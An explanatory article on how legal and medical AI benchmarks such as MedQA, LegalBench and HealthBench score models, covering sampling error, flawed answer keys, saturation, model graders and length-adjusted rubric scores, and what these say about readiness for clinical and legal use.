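# Legal and medical benchmarks for AI, and what they show about readiness for high-stakes use

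## What the benchmarks are and what a decision about use has to settle

Legal and medical benchmarks are sets of test tasks that developers, researchers and buyers use to compare how well AI models handle questions from law and medicine. Most of the models are large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text, then write a reply to a typed request a fragment of a word at a time. Several models now score near the top of well-known medical and legal tests, and their makers and others cite the scores as evidence that the models can advise patients, clients and the professionals who serve them.

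A benchmark score can be accurate and still leave open whether a system is ready for a particular use. A hospital that wants a reference tool for its doctors, a law firm that wants first drafts and a company that wants to sell advice to the public may all see the same score of 97%, but each needs different things to be true before it can rely on that score.

### How a benchmark produces a number

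A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Each question, conversation or task is an *item*. MedQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, gives a typical item. A 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease of a chloride transporter and a history of bronchitis, and her brother has similar infections and is infertile. Which effect of a vitamin deficiency is most likely? To get this right by reasoning, a model has to identify cystic fibrosis, link it to poor absorption of fat and therefore of vitamin K, and choose "prolonged PT" (slow clotting) over three effects of other deficiencies. A program then compares the letter of the model's answer with the answer key, and the score is the share of items where the two match.

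Even a rule that simple can measure things other than medical knowledge. Cohere's model Command R+ scored 2.65% on Vals AI's run, though random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Vals AI notes that the model had trouble putting its answer in the required form.

Much professional work has no answer key, because a reply to a worried patient or a memo to a client can be good in many ways. To score this kind of work, experts write a *rubric* for each item, which is a list of criteria that each carry points or a pass-or-fail mark. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give points for "tells the user to call emergency services" and take points off for "suggests waiting until morning". Experts cannot read every answer from every model, so a second AI model, the *model grader*, usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and its mistakes become part of the score.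 OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark works this way. It has 5,000 conversations, with criteria from 262 physicians in 26 specialties, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review from Hallym University in South Korea.

### Three claims behind one score

People use a high score to support at least three claims, often without saying which:

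1. The model can do the task.
2. The model does it dependably, across different cases and on repeated tries.
3. Acting on the model's output is safe in a given setting.

Take advice on chest pain. Suppose an item describes a 58-year-old man who is sweating and has crushing pain that spreads to his left arm, and the model chooses "call an ambulance". That is evidence of capability. Dependability is about the neighboring cases: the woman who reports nausea and an aching jaw, the patient who mentions the pain only in a third message, the same words typed on ten different days. Safety depends on much that lies outside the model. A man at home at two in the morning may leave out the arm pain because he blames it on gardening, or he may get the right advice and go back to bed. (And a model that sends every sore rib to the emergency department would ace the item above while being a poor service.)

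Another example is a client who asks whether a filing deadline has passed. A capable model finds the right time limit and counts the days correctly, which in US federal courts includes applying the rule that a period ending on a Saturday usually extends to the next working day. A dependable model also gets the date right when the state or type of claim changes, or when the period starts on the day the client discovered an injury rather than the day it happened. Safety depends on whether anyone checks the date while there is still time to file. An error in either direction can end the case, but a client wrongly told that the deadline has passed never files, so nobody discovers the error.

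The evidence for capability is strong. A study in *Science*, summarized by the medical reference service epocrates, found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of hard diagnostic tasks, including some real emergency department cases. o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list of candidates for 78.3% of 143 published case puzzles. o1 dates from 2024, and its successors are stronger.

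Average accuracy alone doesn't show how dependable a model is. A model with 90% accuracy might answer the same nine in ten questions correctly every time, or it might have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on each try. In the second case, if the tries are independent, the chance of answering one question correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Both models would get the same score, but the consistent one is much easier to work with because its users can learn which cases not to give it.

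Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes an analysis of a language-model tool that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care across almost 1,500 real patient encounters. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of encounters. But the clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their documentation, and when they did act on one, they were more likely to take up a harmful suggestion than a beneficial one. A test of the model alone would have measured its agreement with guidelines, but not its effect on clinicians' decisions or which suggestions they followed.

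Low scores also need careful interpretation. A paper in *Nature Health* led to headlines that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, had underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. According to Kucharski, a member of OpenAI's health team replied that the test forced a multiple-choice answer after a single message, and that the worrying cases came from two scenarios, with roughly 85% from one of them. When OpenAI allowed free-form replies, over 80% of those cases produced a request for more context. OpenAI has an interest in defending its product, and a request for more context doesn't show that the model would then give the right advice. But a group at Macquarie University made a similar objection to the format, and the 52% figure looks like an unreliable estimate of how often ordinary users would have an emergency underestimated.

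### Four settings, in order of risk

No one can assess the claim about safety without knowing the setting in which a model will be used. Most proposals involve one of four settings, the riskiest of which uses an *agent*, a model with tools that let it take actions such as sending a message or booking an appointment.

| Setting | Chest pain | Filing deadline | Who can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
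| A professional looks something up | A doctor asks when to repeat a blood test | A lawyer asks which rule governs the counting of days | The professional, who still makes the decision |
| A professional reviews a draft | A nurse edits the model's reply to a patient's message | A lawyer edits a memo that gives the last filing date | The reviewer, by reading closely and checking the facts |
| A member of the public gets advice directly | A man at home asks whether to go to the hospital | A tenant asks whether she can still appeal an eviction | The person asking, who often cannot judge the answer |
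| An agent acts by itself | Software reads a message and books a routine visit | Software works out the date and schedules the filing | Possibly nobody, until the harm appears |

Drafts rank above lookups because a draft becomes the finished work unless the reviewer changes it, while the answer to a lookup is one input to a decision the doctor or lawyer still has to make. Reviewers also notice a wrong sentence more easily than a missing one.

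Advice to the public and action by an agent are *unsupervised use*, meaning that no qualified person checks the output before someone acts on it. The other two settings can also become unsupervised. If a lawyer looks up a date with AI and copies it without opening the rule, that is unsupervised use, regardless of the firm's policy. Professional duties discourage this. According to the D.C. Bar's summary, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 covers competence and supervision, among other duties, and requires lawyers to understand reasonably well what an AI tool can and cannot do. Such a duty helps by establishing who is responsible for an error, but someone still has to find the error.

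The order is only a default. For example, an agent that sends appointment reminders carries less risk than a tool that a doctor uses to look up a drug dose for an infant.

### How far the scores have risen

MedQA appeared in 2020. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT in late 2022, got 58.47% on Vals AI's sample of 2,000 MedQA questions. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, got 81.99%, and o1 got 96.52%. By April 2026 almost every new model scored above 95%, and Vals AI stopped running the test. In law, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, but researchers later disputed that percentile.

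Then came a perfect score. On September 8, 2026, Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported a 100% on MedQA for Darwin, a model from OpenEvidence, whose medical search tool is popular with US clinicians. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the details: Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. In questions, those rivals missed about two, five and six. (OpenEvidence had already announced a 100% in 2025, but that was on the licensing exam and with an earlier system.)

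A score of 660 out of 660 does not rule out errors. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the true error rate at 3 divided by the number of questions, or about 0.45%. OpenEvidence says clinicians sent it over 40 million queries in 30 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. An error rate of 0.45% on that many queries would mean about 180,000 errors. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because clinicians' queries are not exam questions and Darwin is not the model that answers most of them.

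Darwin's results on other tests are lower. Fierce Healthcare lists 72.8% on MedXpertQA, 82.7% on HealthBench Professional and 87.2% on NOHARM, all ahead of the next-best models in the company's comparison. The Hallym review found the same pattern across 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests closer to practice, such as making a diagnosis or handling a conversation. The reviewers stopped searching in August 2025, so the absolute numbers are out of date, and percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable. A headline usually reports the test with the highest score, which is a poor guide to results on the others.

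Legal scores have climbed more slowly. On LegalBench, a large collection of short legal reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 64.37% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.46%. The top score on October 13, 2026 was 88.56%, from Claude Fable 5, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). About two thirds of the gain since GPT-3.5 had come by GPT-4 Turbo. Flawed questions may account for part of the remaining gap. One item asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. Rule 5 also covers notice, and the question doesn't specify which notice, but a model that chose Rule 5 lost the point.

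### Who uses the models now

Doctors mostly use AI for lookups and drafts. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, compared with 38% in 2023. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* (2026) interprets the same survey as showing that 81% work in an organization that uses AI and 72% report at least one known use, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. If that reading is right, the 72% figure is the one to compare with earlier years. O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) reports that the most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%. Physicians also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages (19%) and to assist with diagnosis (17%).

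Estimates of how many lawyers use AI depend on what the survey asks. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) found that 83% of more than 700 respondents use AI at work. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of law-firm attorneys use it at least once a week, and that the share who use it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47%. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports that just over half of that graduating class use AI regularly at work.

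The public already gets advice directly from AI tools. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of US adults used them for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who had turned to AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same of not having a regular provider. For some of these people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all, which matters when judging whether the chatbot is good enough.

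JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey in which 1,428 people had had a legal dispute in the past two years. Of these, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it, and only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on it alone. Chatbot users were less likely than the others to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%). The survey recruited people online, so it probably missed many who are less comfortable with computers.

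### The order of work

Someone judging a claim of readiness can start with the checks that take the least effort. The first is to find out which items, scoring rule and model version produced the score. It helps to decide at this point what result would count against the tool. Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the licensing exam as unrepresentative if OpenEvidence's system had done badly on it. The next check is to compare scores, which can rank two models only if they come from the same items and use the same scale. Darwin's 100% and o1's 96.52% don't meet this condition because the question samples differ. The third is to test what the score measures, for instance by changing a detail in an item and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

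The next steps are slower and more expensive. Evaluators need to count severe errors separately, because an average score can hide the one answer that leads a heart-attack patient to stay home. Tests with users show whether people give the model the facts it needs and what they do with its reply. Records from courts, clinics and consumer services then show which failures happen outside a study. A hospital, firm or regulator needs all this evidence to decide who should check which outputs, and how closely, before anyone acts on them.

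## Questions with fixed answers: medical exams and LegalBench

Some benchmarks accept only one answer to each question, which the test's creators choose in advance. These tests are easy to score and produce most of the widely reported scores in medicine. MedQA is the best known of them, and LegalBench is the closest equivalent in law.

### MedQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which was built from questions that anyone could read online, some from real US licensing exams and some from mock tests. After duplicates were removed, it had 12,723 questions in English and about 48,000 in Chinese, which most English-language scores exclude. The English set was split at random into 10,178 questions for training systems, 1,272 for tuning them and 1,273 for the final test. In 2020, systems needed the training questions to perform at all well,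 and the best one scored 36.7% on the test. A current chatbot can take the test without this training.

To stay within fair-use rules, Jin and colleagues also shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four. So a MedQA score isn't quite a licensing-exam score, although people often describe it as one. Some of the questions never appeared in an exam, and all of them are a little easier to guess.

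Most items are *vignettes*, short accounts of one patient. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but he recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The four options for the most likely cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. White cells without growth suggest an infection that a routine culture misses, and chlamydia is the obvious candidate after unprotected sex. The diabetes and the mother's arthritis are distractions.

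A model's *accuracy* is the share of questions it answers correctly, with a question about a vitamin counting as much as one about a heart attack. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on all 1,273 test questions in September 2026. The top two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each got 1,205 right (94.66%). The passing mark is about 60%, and the usual figure for human experts is 87%.

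Some reported MedQA scores include questions from outside the 1,273-question test portion. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from the whole collection, so at least 727 of them come from outside that portion. It also ran versions of each question with racial stereotypes inserted. Its top score of 96.52% would equal 1,930.4 correct answers out of 2,000, which is not a whole number, so the score is probably an average over several versions.

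Three other tests often appear beside MedQA:

- *MedMCQA* (2022) introduced 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects. Most ask for a single fact. Some date from 1991, according to *Medmarks* (2026), and medical advice has changed a good deal since then.
- PubMedQA gives the model the abstract of a published study and asks whether it supports a conclusion: yes, no or maybe. The test portion has 500 questions.
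- MMLU is a general test with 57 subjects. Six of them are medical or close to it, with 1,089 test questions between them, as Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, describe.

### LegalBench

LegalBench is a collection of 162 small tests, or tasks, each with its own questions. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (*LegalBench*, 2023) assembled it from 36 sources. It had 40 contributors, according to the project's home page, Hazy Research's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*. Some tasks are older datasets in a new format. Lawyers and legal academics wrote others by hand, after the organizers asked for tasks that would be useful in practice or test a kind of reasoning lawyers find interesting. Most of the law it covers is American.

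LegalBench's tasks cover six kinds of reasoning, four of which follow the steps that American law schools teach. Suppose someone sues a company in federal court, and the court has to decide where the company has its "principal place of business". *Issue-spotting* is recognizing that the case raises this question. *Rule-recall* is remembering that the Supreme Court has defined the phrase as the place where the company's senior officers direct it. *Rule-application* is connecting that rule to the fact that the chief executive and the board work in California, and *rule-conclusion* is giving the answer, California. The other two kinds are *interpretation*, such as working out what a contract clause permits, and *rhetorical understanding*, or recognizing what kind of argument a passage makes.

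One issue-spotting task uses posts from a public legal-aid forum. In the sample post, someone who receives support from social services wonders why the agency has asked for twelve months of bank information. The model has to identify whether the post is about public benefits, and the correct answer is "Yes".

In one LegalBench rule-conclusion task, the model must decide which law governs a contract. The prompt includes the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of rules on commercial transactions, governs sales of movable goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and real estate. If Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, the correct answer is the UCC. Because the prompt includes the rule, the task tests whether a model can apply it, not whether the model already knows it.

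LegalBench's rule-application tasks are the exception to the fixed-answer format. Guha and colleagues judge the model's written explanation on whether it is free of errors and whether it contains any analysis. An explanation that only restates the rule, the facts and the right outcome passes the first check but fails the second.

### Averaging over tasks or over questions

A benchmark made of many tasks needs a rule for combining them. One option is to pool all the questions and compute a single accuracy, which gives large tasks more weight. Another is to compute an accuracy for each task and then average those, which gives every task the same weight. Suppose a benchmark has one task with 900 questions and another with 100:

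| | Large task (900) | Small task (100) | Average over questions | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | 87.5% |

Model A wins by two points under one rule and loses by ten under the other. Pooling the questions makes sense if their mix resembles the work the user wants done, and averaging over tasks makes sense if each task represents a skill the user needs.

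The way test scores are combined can affect whether one model leads another. Nananukul and Kejriwal pooled 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash each got 2,671 of them right, or 86.83%. If the four tests count equally instead, Flash leads by 85.5% to 85.1%, because it did better on the two smaller ones.

A single average also hides differences between tasks. According to Vals AI, the best models score about 92% on LegalBench's issue-spotting and conclusion tasks, but the top score on rhetorical analysis is 84%. A firm should look at the scores for the tasks closest to its intended use, such as issue-spotting for sorting incoming inquiries or rhetorical analysis for analyzing an opponent's brief.

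### How much of a gap is luck

The 1,273 MedQA questions stand in for a much larger pool of questions that someone could have asked. A different draw from that pool would give a slightly different score. The *standard error* estimates how large that difference typically is. For a test scored right or wrong, with accuracy p on n questions, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 95% accuracy on 1,273 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273) ≈ 0.0061, or about 0.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 93.8% to 96.2%, which includes a rival model's score of 96%.

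That overlap isn't quite a test of whether one model is better, since both scores are uncertain. If two models scored 95% and 96% on separate random samples of 1,273 questions, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.8 points. The one-point lead would then be 1.2 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of about two.

Models are usually tested on the same questions, which makes comparisons more reliable because a batch of hard questions lowers both scores. The comparison then depends only on the questions that exactly one model gets right. Suppose the better model gets 33 questions right that the other misses, and misses 20 that the other gets right. Its lead is 13 questions, with a standard error of about √(33 + 20) ≈ 7.3, so it is still only 1.8 standard errors ahead. A split of 13 to 0 would give the same lead and be convincing, but the two total scores alone don't show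 which split occurred.

The top four models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored 1,205, 1,205, 1,202 and 1,196 on MedQA. Only nine questions separate first place from fourth, so the order could easily change with a new set of questions.

Scores at the top of LegalBench are even closer together. On October 13, 2026, Vals AI had Claude Fable 5 at 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88.30%. The results table does not list the number of questions, but we can estimate how many it would take to trust these gaps. Suppose that, for any two of these models, exactly one is right on only 5% of questions, and that the score pools all questions. Then the 0.26-point gap between first and third reaches two standard errors at about 30,000 questions. The 0.05-point gap between first and second would need about 800,000, or nearly 5,000 for each of the 162 tasks, so it is safe to treat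 the top two as tied.

Averaging over tasks instead of questions makes a score noisier when some tasks have few questions. Vals AI publishes the formula it uses to calculate the standard error for benchmarks with several parts. It multiplies each part's squared weight by its squared standard error, adds up the products, takes the square root and divides by the total weight. For Model A in the table above, this gives a standard error of 0.8 points when the 1,000 questions are pooled and 2.5 points when the two tasks count equally. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 100-question task.

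Vals AI notes that its error bars for single runs don't cover changes in the prompt or randomness in a model's replies. Its LegalBench table lists Grok 3 Mini Reasoning twice at the same price, with scores of 83.14% and 81.92%, presumably under different settings. That difference is more than four times the gap between the first- and third-ranked models.

### Saturation and the answer key

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer separates them. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't affect the ranking. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison answered the same 668 MedQA questions correctly, and all twelve missed the same 12. More than half the test therefore didn't help rank the models, even though the group included some fairly weak ones.

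Harder questions show larger differences between models. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports results for four models on MedQA and on its own, much harder test. The best, OpenAI's o1, led the runner-up, DeepSeek-R1, by 96.0% to 92.4% on MedQA and by 44.7% to 37.8% on MedXpertQA, so the gap nearly doubled. Both models are old now, and the room for improvement on MedXpertQA is shrinking too, with OpenEvidence's Darwin at 72.8%.

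The top scores on LegalBench are also close together. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the table by what Vals AI described as a few percentage points. Its score of 84.32% now ranks 35th, and the top ten models are within 1.6 points of each other.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. On PubMedQA, GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023, and the best model in the 2026 study scored 81.6%. Models probably improved more at reading abstracts over those three years than the 0.4-point gain indicates. All twelve models missed the same 42 of the 500 questions, and many of the disputes were over whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". That choice is subjective, so a model can't determine the accepted answer by reasoning alone.

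MedQA also has flawed questions. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers asked at least three US physicians to answer each of the 1,273 test questions and check the recorded answer. The researchers estimated that 3.8% of the questions lack information needed to answer them, such as a figure or lab results. Another 2.9% probably have a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% have more than one defensible answer.

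If 2.9% of the answers in the key are wrong, or about 37 questions, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97%. A model that scores 95% misses 64 questions, and errors in the key could account for more than half of them.

But models do better on the flawed questions than this suggests. When the Google researchers removed them, their model's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%, so it must have given the recorded answer to roughly four in five of the flawed questions. This is partly because a vignette can often make the answer clear without the missing photograph. The physicians may also have flagged some sound questions, since they agreed with one another least, at 87.6%, on which answer keys were wrong. The remaining explanation is that the model had learned the recorded answers, perhaps from copies of the questions in its training data.

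Other audits point to the same problem and show how hard it is to confirm. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians who could not see the answer key answered 319 MedQA questions that a version of GPT-4 had mostly got wrong. On the first 149, they agreed with the key only 45.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 57.6% on the last 170, after the researchers told them that the model did badly on these questions. Often nobody could tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong, and some disagreements may have come from differences between British training and American exam answers.

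Across the four tests, there were 107 questions that every model missed. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys for these questions, and it judged 65 of the keys wrong, outdated or open to another answer. It flagged none of the 60 comparison questions that every model had answered correctly. Clinicians still need to review the flags, because a single AI model did the checking and models can share mistakes. Removing every flagged question, including 60 on which the leading models had disagreed, didn't change the order of the twelve models, so bad keys seem to affect how close a model can get to 100% more than which model comes first.

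Bruce reported that Darwin scored 100% on 660 questions, about half the number in the standard test. If those questions were drawn at random from that test and the physicians' estimates are right, the answer key was wrong on about 19 of them. To score 100%, Darwin would have had to give the same wrong answers as the key.

A more likely explanation is that someone had removed the flawed questions first. Three rival models also scored above 99% on the same 660 questions, while no model in Vals AI's MedQA run had passed 96.52%. The rivals were newer, which accounts for some of the difference, but it would be strange for all of them to have learned the same errors in the answer key so thoroughly. If the flawed questions were removed, the 100% score is strong evidence of exam knowledge, though it doesn't prove an error rate of zero. Otherwise, the last two or three percentage points measure agreement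 with a flawed answer key. Anyone relying on the figure would need to ask OpenEvidence which 660 questions it used.

### What a fixed answer can and can't test

Fixed-answer tests are good at measuring how much a model knows and whether it can recognize the best of several options. A model can't score 95% on MedQA without a great deal of medical knowledge. The tests can also be scored without expert judgment or a model grader. But recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the options, average accuracy on three of their tests fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

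This format doesn't test whether a model would ask for a fact it lacks. In the chlamydia vignette, the decisive fact comes after the words "When asked about recent travel", so someone has already asked and the patient has already admitted what happened. A man typing to a chatbot at home might mention his pain and his girlfriend but leave out Cancún. The most important skill in that conversation is asking about other partners, and a model can answer the exam question correctly without it.

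The scoring also favors guessing over declining to answer, because a blank and a wrong choice both score zero, while a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of earning a point. One MedQA question describes a 60-year-old man with a rare skin condition and depends on a figure that the text version omits. The medical students who checked questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed it as unanswerable. On MedQA, a model that guessed correctly would score higher than one that replied "I would need to see the picture," even though that reply would be better in a clinic.

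LegalBench avoids uncertainty in a different way, by including only questions with unambiguous answers. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable lawyers can disagree when facts are unclear, and many clients go to a lawyer with that sort of problem.

A model can also pick the right letter or correctly answer "Yes" without being able to give useful advice. The man with chlamydia needs to hear that he should get treatment and that his girlfriend needs a test, in words that make him likely to tell her. The person on the legal-aid forum wants to know why the agency is asking for a year of bank records and what happens to the payments if the agency doesn't get them.

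## Medical conversations, records and tasks graded by rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests whether a model can give the kind of advice that the man with chlamydia needs. Each of its 5,000 items is a conversation ending with a user's message, and the model must write the reply.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI generated some of the conversations synthetically and took others from adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail. None are records of real consultations. The users include laypeople and health professionals, and OpenAI chose the conversations partly for their difficulty. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* lists seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking missing context, global health, tasks with health data, matching the reply to the user's expertise, responding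 under uncertainty, and choosing how much detail to give. The chlamydia question did not test whether a model seeks missing context.

Together, the 262 physicians who wrote the rubrics have practiced in 60 countries and are proficient in 49 languages, according to HLTH (2025), a health-industry events company. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

### How the points add up

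Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty of up to 10 if it describes something harmful. OpenAI based the original model grader on its GPT-4.1, as TechRound, a startup news site, reports. The score for a conversation is:

points for the criteria met / total of the positive points

A reply "meets" a negative criterion by doing the harmful thing it describes, and the penalty lowers the numerator but not the denominator.

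Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what she can take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen would raise her risk of serious bleeding. A rubric for this invented item might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests acetaminophen and gives a daily limit | +10 | met | not met |
| Tells her to check with a pharmacist or doctor because of the warfarin | +7 | met | met |
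| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | met | met |
| Says ibuprofen is fine to take | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | 14/22 (64%) | 12/22 (55%) |

Answer A is thorough, but it adds that a few days of ibuprofen won't hurt if the knee is still sore. Answer B is cautious and a bit unhelpful because it names no painkiller. Answer A scores nine points higher, even though its advice about ibuprofen could put the patient in the hospital.

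This can happen because the formula only adds and subtracts, so enough good content can offset the penalty for a dangerous line. A bigger penalty wouldn't fix this item, since even at the maximum of −10, Answer A would score 12/22 and tie with Answer B.

Averaging over conversations further reduces the dangerous sentence's effect on the score. If a model put a sentence like that into one in every hundred otherwise perfect replies, its average would fall by about 0.36 points, which would be easy to miss between one model release and the next.

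Scoring this way is still useful because the positive points keep a model from ranking first by only telling every user to see a doctor, which would avoid nearly all the penalties. HealthBench is a reasonable measure of the overall quality of replies, but a buyer worried about errors like the ibuprofen sentence needs a benchmark that counts harmful errors separately and labels their severity.

### How far to trust the grader

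The grader, GPT-4.1, makes tens of thousands of yes-or-no decisions. OpenAI compared a sample of them with physicians' decisions about the same replies using *macro F1*, which averages how accurately a grader identifies "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71. OpenAI also compared physicians with one another in the same way, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

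So the grader is about as good as a physician at this job, but physicians don't agree with each other very well. Whether a reply "clearly explains when to seek care" is a judgment call. MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks from Stanford, reports a similar result using a different statistic, on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.47 between a panel of AI graders and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

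Random grading mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, so a model's average score can be fairly steady even when many individual verdicts are doubtful. A consistent bias in the grader, however, shifts the average. For example, if the grader gives credit for a passing mention where a physician would want a clear instruction, a model that mentions everything gains undeserved points on many criteria.

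OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* compared models with physicians without using an AI grader. Physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 replies, comparing the physicians' with the models', and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. This supports the finding that models can write better replies than doctors without relying on a model grader. The result still depends on OpenAI's choice of conversations, and physicians reading text on a screen may favor thorough replies as much as a model grader does.

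### Consensus, Hard and Professional

OpenAI reports three other versions of the benchmark in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

HealthBench Consensus uses only the 34 criteria that at least two physicians validated, each of which recurs across many conversations. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that the models of early 2025 handled badly. OpenAI reported that year that GPT-4o scored 0.0 on Hard and that o3, its best model on the test at the time, scored 31.6.

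HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers clinicians' own work, which TechTarget divides into consulting on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to its abstract, reproduced by the research aggregator Wizwand, OpenAI chose the examples from a pool of 15,079. Examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the benchmark as in the pool. If 10% of the pool was difficult, for instance, about 35% of the benchmark would be. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to make a model fail. A score of 65 on this test is therefore a poor guide to how often a doctor would be unhappy with an ordinary reply.

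OpenAI also had a physician in the matching specialty answer each task, again with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product for health professionals, outscored the physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out the problem that OpenAI tested its own models on a benchmark it built. The grader, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model.

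It's unclear whether this favors OpenAI's models overall. Choosing examples that they do poorly on puts them at a disadvantage against rivals with different weaknesses, but a grader from the same model family might score their style more highly. OpenAI has made the benchmark public, so a rival or a hospital can rerun it with another grader and see whether the models' ranking changes.

The main comparisons on Professional average the scores of eight replies per example. This makes the result steadier, but a model that gives eight decent replies can get the same score as one that gives seven excellent replies and one terrible one.

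### The correction for length

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. A model can gain points by listing every possible cause of a headache, even if the person reading would have been better off with the two likely ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports a length-adjusted score next to the raw score. A reply of 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, keeps its raw score. On HealthBench Professional, every additional 500 characters cost 1.47 points, and shorter replies gain points at the same rate:

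length-adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500

GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 and an average reply of 3,185 characters, which gives:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 68.2 − 3.5 = 64.7

The rate is different for each version of the benchmark. Here are Astra and the older GPT-5.5 on all four:

| Version | Points off per extra 500 characters | GPT-5.5 raw | GPT-5.5 adjusted | Astra raw | Astra adjusted |
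|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| Hard | 3.92 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
| Consensus | 0.20 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Professional | 1.47 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

On the original HealthBench, the correction decides which model is ahead. GPT-5.5 leads by 1.5 points on the raw score and trails by 1.8 after the adjustment, because its replies averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's averaged 1,760. Whether Astra improved on this test depends on how much a reader values brevity. On Professional, Astra is well ahead either way. (OpenEvidence's 82.7% for Darwin on Professional can't go next to Astra's 64.7 until someone knows whether the company applied the same correction.)

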